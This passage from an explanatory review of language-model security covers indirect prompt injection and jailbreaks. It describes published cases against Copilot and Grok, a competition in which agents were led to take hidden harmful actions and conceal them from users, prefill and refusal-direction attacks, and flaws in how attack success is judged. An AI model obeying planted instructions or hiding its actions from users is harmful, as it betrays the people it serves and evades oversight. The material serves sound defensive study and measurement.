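| Grok 4 Fast | 42.6% | 70.6 | 2.8 | 4.1 |

For all four models, the framing of the request made the largest difference. Across the benchmark, stories, structured documents and academic framings generally worked best. The choice of picture mattered much less, although this column compares five relevant pictures with one another rather than with no picture.

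An average can also hide a serious weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average success rate was only 9.0%, but the gap between its most and least successful framings was 32.1 points, so at least one framing succeeded 32.1% of the time or more. Because the benchmark uses six framings equally often, that framing must account for about 60% of all the successes. Gemini 3 Flash's figures imply a success rate of about 48% for one way of delivering the instruction and 13% for the other, so a developer who tested only the safer form would badly underestimate the risk.

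GPT-5 judged every answer, including its own, which may have biased its score in its favor. All four companies have since released stronger models. The benchmark also does not test split meaning or computed pictures, so GPT-5's score of 2.2% is not evidence that it would resist them.

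## What happens when the attack is hidden in material the model reads for a user?

In indirect prompt injection, the user is honest, but an attacker puts hostile text in something the model reads for the user, such as a web page, email, document or picture. The cinema chatbot's user asked an ordinary question about a review and got the answer that the review's author had planted.

In direct prompt injection, the hostile instruction is in the user's own message. This form became known in 2022, when developers were building applications that pasted a user's text after their own instructions. A translation service, for example, might receive a text that asks for a joke, and write the joke instead of a translation. Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking when the developer's instructions are safety rules. In the indirect form, which Kai Greshake and colleagues described in early 2023, the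 attacker puts the instruction in something the chatbot will read, and so doesn't need access to the chatbot itself. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with demonstrating data theft in deployed systems.

Indirect attacks may also work more often than direct ones. OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded with about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, while attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The two tests may have differed in other ways, so the gap is only suggestive.

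### Instructions and data in one sequence

When someone asks the cinema chatbot about a review, the program behind it joins the developer's instruction, the user's question and the text of the review, which it has fetched from a website, into one sequence. Markers separate the parts, but the markers are tokens too. The model then gives each possible answer $y$ a probability:

$$P(y \mid s, u, d)$$

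Here $s$ is the developer's instruction, $u$ is the user's question and $d$ is the review. All three affect the answer through the same calculation, and no separate step checks which of them the model should treat as instructions.

The model can't ignore $d$, because a correct answer depends on what the review says. The review should affect the content of the answer without changing the task, and the model can only make that distinction by interpreting the words. Sometimes the user wants the model to follow instructions in a document, such as the installation steps for a program.

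Training can make a model more likely to follow the user's task than a planted instruction, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the log-odds favour the user's task by 5. The model then follows the planted instruction with probability $1/(1+e^{5})$, or about 0.7%. If the attacker finds a wording that cuts the log-odds to 1, that probability rises to about 27%. More training can raise the log-odds again, but the attacker can keep looking for better wordings.

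Several defences try to help the model tell instructions from data by labelling the data. Nguyen and colleagues describe spotlighting, which marks or encodes untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and StruQ, which trains the model on prompts with special delimiters between instructions and data. They also tested adding protective instructions to the prompt, which lowered the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on a selection of cases where attacks often worked. The attacks came from a fixed set, and an attacker who adapts to the defence may do better.

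### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. A website that looks up films by title might paste whatever a visitor types into an SQL query. If the text contains a command, the database may run it, and the visitor could then read or alter the entire database.

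Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a query with an empty slot for the title, which fixes what the command is. The visitor's text then fills the slot, and the database only compares it with stored titles, whatever it contains.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection. A database handles commands and data differently, so developers can enforce the separation. A language model processes both by predicting the next token, so no part of its input is certain to be treated only as data. Blocking known attack phrases doesn't solve this because an attacker can rephrase them endlessly.

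He suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that someone without those privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models inherently confusable. He also warns that the problems with SQL injection may be repeated. Websites adopted databases before most had dealt with that attack, and a decade of data leaks followed.

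### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to hijack agents, models that carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser. Each of the 41 scenarios began with a legitimate task already under way. In one, a user had asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The contestant wrote part of a marketing email in the inbox and had to get the assistant to mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

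In most scenarios, a program checked whether the model had taken the harmful action, and a judge model checked whether its final reply concealed this from the user. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Because success usually required concealment, these rates understate how often the models did something harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the concealment criteria in about half of those cases. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) found that the reply's traces of an injection depended on whether the agent went back to the user's task afterwards. If it did, the user might get the expected summary and have no reason to read the agent's action log.

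The risk also varied a lot between scenarios, so the overall success rate is a poor guide to the risk in any one use of the model. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 in the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, an average of roughly 320 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, they would have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios, but they succeeded in only 13. They didn't divide their attempts evenly, which may explain part of the gap.

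Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. Contestants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to trigger, while a real attacker would often have to guess. But a real attacker can send the same email to thousands of people.

The attacks that succeeded against the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, were also the most likely to work on other models. The benchmark included 44 of these attacks, and between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Ball and colleagues found a similar imbalance with computed suffixes.

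Attacks succeeded more often in *INFUSE* than in the competition. Nguyen and colleagues tested 19 models on 40 computing tasks, with instructions planted in places such as source files and program output. Attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, and the rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. The benchmark included several small or old models and didn't require concealment, so its higher rates don't contradict the competition's lower ones. No model openly refused in more than 1% of runs, so models that resisted an attack usually did so without an explicit refusal.

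### Instructions hidden in a picture

An attacker can also hide written instructions in a picture that an innocent user later shows to a model. In FigStep, by contrast, the user deliberately puts a forbidden request in an image.

Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, tested this with 500 photographs of cats and dogs. The model, Llava-Next-72B, had to choose the animal's breed from four options. Zhu's program picked one of the wrong breeds at random and added to the photograph a written instruction to name that breed. It placed the words where the colour was most uniform and changed each pixel value by no more than a set amount, so that a person would be unlikely to notice. Without an attack, the model got 9.0% of the questions wrong.

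| Largest change per pixel value | Wrong answers, hidden text | Attacker's chosen answer, hidden text | Attacker's chosen answer, best gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 41.2% | 37.6% | 7.8% |
| 16/255 | 66.6% | 65.4% | 11.8% |
| 32/255 | 77.0% | 76.6% | 12.6% |

Nearly all the wrong answers at the two higher settings were the ones the attacker wanted, which suggests that the model was following the instruction rather than just failing to recognise the animal. The comparison with gradient attacks is less fair than it looks, because Zhu computed those attacks on a 7-billion-parameter model or its image encoder and then transferred them to the larger target, which usually weakens them. The comparison also uses the best hidden-text results from several font sizes.

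Model size mattered in a preliminary test with a picture of a tiger and plainly visible text. Every model could read the text, but the open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters didn't follow it. Llava-Next-72B, Qwen-VL-Max and OpenAI's GPT-4 models followed a simple instruction to give a greeting instead of a description. Only the GPT-4 models followed a harder one, to describe a cat in place of the tiger. The test used only one picture, but the result makes sense because an attacker can hijack a model this way only if the model can carry out the instruction. Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, similarly conclude that an attack's success depends both on whether the model can read the text and on whether it refuses to comply.

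But models don't keep getting easier to hijack as they become more capable. Among the 13 models in the competition, those that scored higher on a difficult science test were slightly less vulnerable, although the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

### Grok and Copilot in 2026

Researchers have found the same weakness in assistants that the public already uses. In August 2026, the security company Adversa AI disclosed that asking xAI's chatbot Grok to summarise a hostile web page could send the user's chat data to an attacker, without the user clicking anything or seeing a warning. *Grok Can Be Tricked Into Handing Your Chat History* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports that the data included the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and current chat history. The attack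 worked in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts, too few for a precise rate but enough to show that it wasn't a fluke. Adversa had told xAI about the attack on 3 June and could still reproduce it on 19 August.

Hidden text in a Word document could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, change the numbers in a report and copy the hidden text into the finished file, which could then affect the next document. Constantin (2026) reported this in July in *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure*. The researcher Håkon Måløy gave Microsoft 144 days before publishing the details in En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026). Constantin writes that Microsoft made two fixes in that time, but neither removed the underlying flaw.

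Another set of flaws in the same product let an email leak a company's data even if the recipient never opened it. The attack began when the user made an ordinary request and Copilot retrieved the email while answering. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the three versions of the attack on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and that the researchers at Cato AI Labs knew of no real attacks.

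An injection can also outlast the conversation. The security company Varonis found that a web page summarised by Microsoft's Copilot could plant instructions in the user's stored memory, where they survived a change of password (TechRadar, *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*). Microsoft learned of this and two related flaws in December 2025 and fixed them in mid-August 2026. Varonis found no evidence that anyone had abused them.

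### Can training solve the problem?

David C thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection in current models, because their defences impose a distinction between instructions and data that next-token prediction lacks. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, calls prevention impossible in the general case but adds that developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks. A reader commented on the post that the paper Schneier linked to concerns jailbreaks, and that other designs might avoid the weakness. The objection is fair, because the argument applies to models that read instructions and data as a single token sequence, and a future model might process trusted and untrusted text differently.

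Training has made attacks harder. In test results that Schneier quotes, an attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% with up to 15. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

A perfect score on 129 scenarios is still compatible with a real failure rate. If the scenarios were a random sample of those the model will meet, and it failed in 2.3% of all such scenarios, it would pass all 129 about 5% of the time:

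$$(1 - 0.023)^{129} \approx 0.05$$

Attackers also don't choose their scenarios at random. Willison (2026), a programmer who helped popularise the term "prompt injection", makes this point about a test in which 6,000 attempts failed. He argues that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed, and advises against using a model where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

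### Limiting what the assistant may do

Developers can instead assume that some injections will succeed and limit the damage. David C recommends safeguards in ordinary program code, which the model can't override even when an attacker has misled it. He cites a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then use only the tools that the developer would give a stranger.

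Nguyen and colleagues mention two designs that apply this idea, plan-then-execute and context isolation. Suppose the cinema chatbot can also send emails and look up bookings. With plan-then-execute, it decides before reading the review that it will fetch the text, find the critic's verdict and show it to the user. The surrounding program blocks any other step, so a planted instruction to email the user's bookings to a stranger fails even if the model tries to follow it. With context isolation, a second model with no tools could read the review and pass back only "liked" or "disliked".

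These restrictions are closer to the SQL remedy than training is, but they make the assistant less useful. People want an assistant that can read an email and carry out reasonable requests in it, and a plan made before reading the email can't include those steps. Developers also have to implement the restrictions correctly. In the Copilot email attacks, a documented block on outgoing traffic failed.

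Even if a model's actions are perfectly restricted, an attack can still change its answer. A cinema chatbot that can reply only "liked" or "disliked" can still give the wrong reply. The hidden text in Zhu's photographs only had to change the name of a breed, and the Word document could do harm by changing a few figures in a report.

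## Why do trained models give way to crafted prompts?

Prompt injection works partly because instructions and data reach the model in one sequence. Jailbreaks need a further explanation, because the developer has trained the model to refuse the attacker's request. Researchers have looked for causes in the training goals, the first words of the answer and the vectors inside the network. Each explanation fits some attacks much better than others.

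### Conflicting goals and gaps in training

*Jailbroken* proposes the best-known explanation, in which safety training can fail in two ways. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt for which the first two objectives favour a harmful answer. The second is mismatched generalisation, in which the model can understand a request that its refusal training doesn't cover.

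If competing objectives explain an attack, the exact instruction that creates the conflict should matter. Researchers tested this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. When they told the model to begin with an enthusiastic phrase, it answered 22% of the requests, but only 6% when the phrase was a neutral greeting. When they gave it rules against the usual wording of a refusal, it answered 25%, but it answered none when they reversed those rules. The differences are only five and eight requests, so their size is uncertain, but both are in the predicted direction.

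If mismatched generalisation explains these failures, a model can become easier to attack as it becomes more capable. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 3% of requests written in base64, and 91% of its replies were unclear because it couldn't read the code. GPT-4 could read it and gave harmful answers to 34%. Developers should also be able to close a particular gap by training on it, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion did by adding refusals of past-tense requests to a model's training data. Encodings such as base64 now almost never work on the strongest models.

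Training a model to resist one type of attack may leave it vulnerable to others. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role-play, and it refused every role-play attack in the study. It also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format, which suggests that it had learned to reject the format rather than the harm. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one other attack succeeded. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesizes that techniques a model resists individually can succeed when combined.

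The main weakness of this account is its indirect evidence. The researchers couldn't inspect the training of closed models, so they inferred the cause from which prompts worked. Both labels can also fit the same attack. A role-play prompt might succeed because its instructions conflict with the safety training or because the training contained few requests like it, and researchers can't tell which from the success rate alone. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood.

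### Refusal in the first few tokens

Another explanation is that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of the model's answer, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock phrases.

Such a phrase greatly reduces harmful answers even without safety training. The researchers started each answer with a refusal in versions of Llama 2 and Gemma that had received no such training. Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, and Gemma's fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Ordinary text rarely follows "I cannot" with the thing refused, so the models had already learned to continue a refusal once it had begun.

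Qi and colleagues then compared each safety-trained model with its untrained counterpart, token by token, on harmful answers written in advance. At position $k$, they measured

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{trained}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, P_{\text{untrained}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big),$$

where $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ the answer up to that point. This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability, and grows as their predictions differ. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the two models continued it in much the same manner.

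Suppose a model begins with a refusal 99% of the time, but continues a compliant opening into a full harmful answer 90% of the time. A plain request then succeeds with probability $0.01 \times 0.9$, or 0.9%. An attacker who can supply the opening succeeds 90% of the time, without changing what the model learned about later tokens. GCG exploits the same weakness by optimizing the prompt only to produce a compliant opening.

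The usual training methods rarely teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers almost never begin one with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal seldom produces a harmful opening, so it is seldom penalised for continuing it. When Qi and colleagues added examples that start harmfully and turn into refusals, the model became more robust to several attacks. This is better evidence of a causal link than the token comparison alone.

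*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), a study from the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, found the weakness across newer open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The researchers tested 50 models from six developers by writing the start of each model's answer. An attacker who could try all the prepared openings succeeded on nearly 100% of requests for most of the leading models, and on 75% for the most robust, Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones.

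These rates are based on up to 115 attempts per request, which matters more for some models than others. With as many attempts but no prepared opening, DeepSeek-R1 already gave a harmful answer to 83% of requests, while several other models resisted far better.

Avoiding a refusal in the first few words is only part of the explanation, because the content of the opening also matters. Starting a response with a generic agreement succeeded on an average of only 19.6% of requests across six recent models, so models can often return to a refusal after a few compliant words.

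Refusal does not have to be shallow. *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats shallow refusal as typical of current models, but describes a model trained to assess the request before deciding how to answer. Its predictions differed from those of the untrained version throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision. The first token also isn't always a reliable sign of refusal. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an answer can begin with the same token whether the model refuses or complies. For example, "I" might start an apology or the first line of a sonnet.

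### A direction for refusal

Researchers can also look inside the network for what produces a refusal. At each token position, a vector passes from layer to layer, and each layer adds to it. For each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) averaged these vectors over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other.

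With vectors of only two numbers, the harmful average might be $(1, 5)$ and the harmless average $(1, 1)$. The difference is $(0, 4)$, so the direction is the second coordinate. In general, if $\hat{r}$ is the direction scaled to length 1, this formula removes it from a vector $v$:

$$v' = v - (\hat{r} \cdot v)\,\hat{r}$$

In the example, $(2, 5)$ becomes $(2, 0)$. When the researchers removed the direction at every layer and position, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. Scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, so the effect was fairly specific to refusal. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

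Arditi and colleagues then traced how an adversarial suffix affects this direction in one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. The refusal signal was high for 128 harmful requests. It stayed high with a random suffix but fell to about the level of a harmless request with the adversarial one. Attention heads are parts of a layer that each compute their own attention weights. The eight heads that contributed most to the signal normally drew on the words of the request, but with the adversarial suffix they drew mainly on the suffix. The researchers stress that they studied only one suffix on one model, and that the direction might represent danger or harm rather than refusal.

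In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later used gradients to search for directions that increase refusal when added and disable it when removed. They found several that work independently, as well as cones of directions in which any mixture of a few basic vectors also controls refusal.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are dangerous, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, but adding any of them had almost the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly changed how it phrased the refusal. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the model still declined about 30% to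 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. The single direction is therefore useful for controlling refusal but doesn't fully describe it.

Recognising harm and refusing are also separate processes in a model. According to *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that the network represents harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place.

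Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B during successful attacks, before the model had written anything.

| Prompt | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High |
| DAN-style role-play | High | Low |
| Rewriting by PAIR | Low | High |
| Request disguised as computer code | Low | Low |

The role-play row fits competing objectives, since the model registers the harm but doesn't refuse. The code row looks more like mismatched generalisation. PAIR is harder to explain, because the attack succeeded even though the refusal signal was high, so that signal alone can't determine the response. The harm signal became strong again for role-play and PAIR, but only after the model had begun writing its answer.

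### How a suffix captures attention

Arditi and colleagues observed a shift in attention but left open whether the attacks depended on it. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested this with 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma 2 2B. They blocked the flow of information from the suffix to the last few tokens before the answer, which mark the start of the model's turn. Almost every attack then failed, whereas blocking the flow to other tokens had much less effect.

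Blocking this flow may make attacks fail only because it stops the suffix from producing a compliant opening. To test this, the researchers began the answer for the model and blocked the flow again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed, so the suffix does more than supply the first words. In the reverse test, they copied the attention output at those final tokens from a successful attack into a failed one, and this made most of the failed attacks succeed.

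GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much to the final tokens as other added text did, including handwritten jailbreak instructions. The larger a suffix's contribution, the more requests it tended to work on. This helps explain how a suffix computed for one request can work on unrelated ones, because it reduces the influence of whatever request comes before it.

The explanation works well for computed suffixes, at least in small models (the largest in the study had 8 billion parameters). It explains little about attacks that use verse, persuasion or a change of tense, where the harmful request is part of the wording and no separate string competes with it.

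### Refusals learned on text

Developers of vision-language models often train the image encoder and the language model separately, then connect them after the language model has learned its refusals from text. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) examined the internal vectors of three such models. Requests with an image formed a separate cluster from text-only requests, even when the image was blank or random noise. Refusals may fail when an image is present because the vectors fall outside the region where the model learned to refuse.

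*Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that image and text vectors match poorly in the layers where the safety mechanism becomes active. A model could therefore correctly describe a dangerous object in an image and still fail to refuse, even though the object's name in text would trigger a refusal.

*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) reports that models with a larger gap between image and text vectors also give more unsafe answers. Safety improved when the researchers reduced the gap during the early training that connects images to text. This supports a causal role for the gap, which the correlation alone could not establish because the models may differ in other ways.

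The gap explains less about newer models. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, blank or random images barely raised the attacks' success rate. Developers may have narrowed the gap or included more images in safety training. The explanation also doesn't apply to pictures that make a request look legitimate, since those work because of what they depict.

### An argument that some prompt must work

All these explanations describe faults that better training might repair. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a vulnerability will remain as long as training makes bad behaviour rare without removing it. Their proof has four premises:

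1. Every sentence has a score for the behaviour in question, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and a model's behaviour is the average score of the next sentence it writes.
2. The model is a mixture of a bad component $P_-$ with weight $\alpha$ and a good component $P_+$ with weight $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ may be tiny but is not zero.
3. The bad component behaves badly after every prompt, with an average score of at most $\gamma$, a number below zero.
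4. The components stay distinguishable. However long the text grows, each new sentence drawn from the bad component favours it over the good one by at least $\beta$ on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

A prompt $s$ changes the weight of the bad component according to Bayes' rule:

$$\text{new weight} = \frac{\alpha P_-(s)}{\alpha P_-(s) + (1-\alpha)P_+(s)}$$

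Suppose that the cinema's chatbot is a mixture of a discreet critic and a gossip who gives away endings, and that the gossip has a weight of 0.001. The attacker fills the prompt with sentences that are each three times as probable from the gossip as from the critic. After seven of them, the odds on the gossip are

$$\frac{0.001}{0.999} \times 3^7 \approx 2.19,$$

which is a probability of $2.19/3.19$, or about 69%. It was 42% after six sentences and reaches 98% after ten.

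The theorem states that for any margin $\varepsilon$, some prompt brings the average score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$, and that a length of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences is enough. Because $\alpha$ appears inside a logarithm, better training buys limited protection. Making the gossip a thousand times rarer, at one in a million, costs the attacker only six or seven more sentences.

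Wolf and colleagues tried the method on Llama 2 13B Chat. They trained a copy to express disagreeable attitudes, then prompted the original model with sentences generated by the copy. The original model became disagreeable within a few sentences. An initial instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. Based on their estimates, they conjectured that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish, which would raise $\beta$ and shorten the prompt needed.

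The proof shows that a working prompt exists, but not that it is easy to find. It builds the prompt from the bad component, which nobody can extract from a real model. The disagreeable copy worked as a substitute, but it needed extra training on examples of the behaviour, and a disagreeable attitude is much easier to bring out than detailed instructions for a crime. A developer could also limit the length of prompts, or make a working one too hard to find.

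A deeper objection is that a model need not be a mixture of personas. Wolf and colleagues reply that a model of training text can always be written as a mixture, because the text comes from many sources. That is true, but none of the components has to stay bad after every prompt. A chatbot that gives away a story's ending in 1% of its sentences, whatever came before, is a counterexample. Its bad behaviour has a non-zero probability, but no prompt can raise that probability above 1%. The theorem doesn't apply because a run of $n$ bad sentences has probability $0.01^n$, which eventually falls below any fixed component weight $\alpha$.

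Many-shot jailbreaking shows that real models respond to earlier text. But Anil and colleagues found that its success follows a power law, so it grows more slowly than a constant factor per sentence would predict. Wolf and colleagues allow for a version in which $\beta$ shrinks as the prompt grows. The third premise would also be weaker for a model trained to return to a refusal after harmful text.

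### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these accounts describe different parts of one failure. Refusal training that covers too few kinds of request can leave a model with little more than a habit of starting refusals in a certain way. An internal signal can trigger that opening, and a suffix can stop the signal from forming by drawing the model's attention away from the request. The text-image gap looks like a case of mismatched generalisation, a flaw that *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) attributes to the safety training of both text-only and multimodal models.

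Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation are competing explanations for why a particular prompt worked. An experiment on an open model could separate them by raising one internal signal at a time during a successful attack. If generalisation failed, the model didn't recognise the harm, and raising the harm signal should bring the refusal back. If objectives competed, the model recognised the harm but other goals prevailed, so the harm signal would already be high and only raising the refusal signal should help. Chua and colleagues' measurements suggest that disguised code would fit the first explanation and role-play the second. They also trained models to raise both signals together, which cut the average success rate of attacks more than fourfold, but this result can't show which signal was missing because both changed at once.

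Under the persona account, a jailbreak shifts the model towards a bad component, so other traits of that component should appear too. To test this, a researcher could follow a successful suffix or poem with an unrelated harmless question and check whether the answer is ruder or less honest than after a matched control. Role-play would suit this test poorly because the prompt already includes an instruction to change character. In Arditi and colleagues' preliminary checks, removing the refusal direction left the model's personality otherwise unchanged, so a model can lose its refusals without taking on a new persona.

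## When does a reworded request count as a successful attack, and how serious is it?

Measuring an attack means deciding whether the model complied, whether its answer was any good, and how much the answer added to what the attacker could already get. Suppose someone asks a cinema chatbot for a film's ending, which it must not reveal, and it replies, "Sure, here is how the film ends." It might then make up an ending or give one that every newspaper has already printed. A judge that only checks for refusals would count both answers as successful attacks, even though a person who knew the film would reject the invented ending and the studio might not care about the printed one.

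### Who or what decides

The simplest way to judge an attack is to check the response for stock refusal phrases, but this counts even nonsense as a success if it contains none of them. Trained classifiers can make similar mistakes. One classified answers as harmful when they contained only technical marker tokens, until the researchers filtered those out.

Many researchers now use a language model as the judge, often with a rubric that splits the verdict into smaller questions, such as whether the attacked model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was. This is fast, but a convincing answer can still be wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Jailbreak Tax* that judging whether dangerous instructions would work takes a lot of expertise, which a judge model or an ordinary human grader may lack.

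Three benchmarks from 2024 each standardised part of how attacks are tested. StrongREJECT uses a rubric to catch "empty" jailbreaks, in which the model stops refusing but gives the attacker little of use. HarmBench found that measured attack success fell as models wrote more, so it set a fixed length for answers. JailbreakBench standardised more of the set-up and specified whether the attacker has white-box access, black-box access or a prompt transferred from another model. MLCommons (2026), a benchmarking organisation, plans to add attacks as code that outsiders can rerun and check.

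Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, doubt that HarmBench's length effect is real. They suspect that the judge makes different mistakes on long answers than on short ones, because extra words at the end of a harmful answer rarely make it harmless. If so, holding answer length constant hides the fault in the judge without correcting it.

### When most alarms are false

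Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers to harmful requests, and 20 of the answers (2%) are actually harmful. The judge detects 90% of harmful answers but also flags 5% of harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The measured success rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and only 18 of the 67 flagged answers (27%) are real successes. In general, if $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $d$ the judge's detection rate and $f$ its false-alarm rate, then

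$$\text{measured rate} = d\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha).$$

With a true rate of 60%, the same judge would report 56%, and 96% of the answers it flagged would be real successes. A judge that works well on a model with a high attack success rate can therefore be badly misleading on a model with a low one. Some current models have rates low enough for this to matter. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that one attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both tested in November 2026. A judge with a 5% false-alarm rate could not measure rates like these without a correction.

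Researchers can make that correction by solving the formula for $\alpha$:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{d - f}$$

In the example, this gives $(0.067 - 0.05)/(0.90 - 0.05) = 0.02$, which is the correct rate. But a small error in $f$ changes the estimate a lot. If the researchers thought the false-alarm rate was 4%, they would estimate the true rate at 3.1%. If they thought it was 6%, they would estimate 0.8%.

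Evaluators could instead count only the answers that two judges both flag. If the judges' mistakes were independent, the pair would detect 81% of harmful answers and flag only 0.25% of harmless ones. The measured rate of harmful answers would be about 1.9%, and 87% of flagged answers would actually be harmful. Two language-model judges probably share some mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

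A judge can also make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two models both succeed 50% of the time, and the judge labels 80% of each model's answers correctly. But it reports success rates of 46% for the first model and 60% for the second, because it detects more of the second model's harmful answers and also raises more false alarms. An earlier team found a similar problem in practice. Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of answering safely, which both a rule and a GPT-4 judge often mistook for a harmful answer. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each type of attack.

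### Why rates from different papers rarely compare

Even with a perfect judge, two success rates may measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The new drug might look better only because its patients were followed for a shorter time.

A 2023 paper reported 89% success on Llama 2 13B for its own method, compared with 31% for GCG. The new method drew eight answers at each of 49 settings for how the model picks its next token, so each request had 392 chances to succeed, while GCG had one. With that many tries, even a request with a 1% chance of success per answer would nearly always succeed at least once.

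Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models and found that the chance of a single answer being harmful stayed near 20% under all settings except those that made the choice of token most random. More randomness mainly gave more requests a small chance of success, which greatly improved the best result out of many answers.

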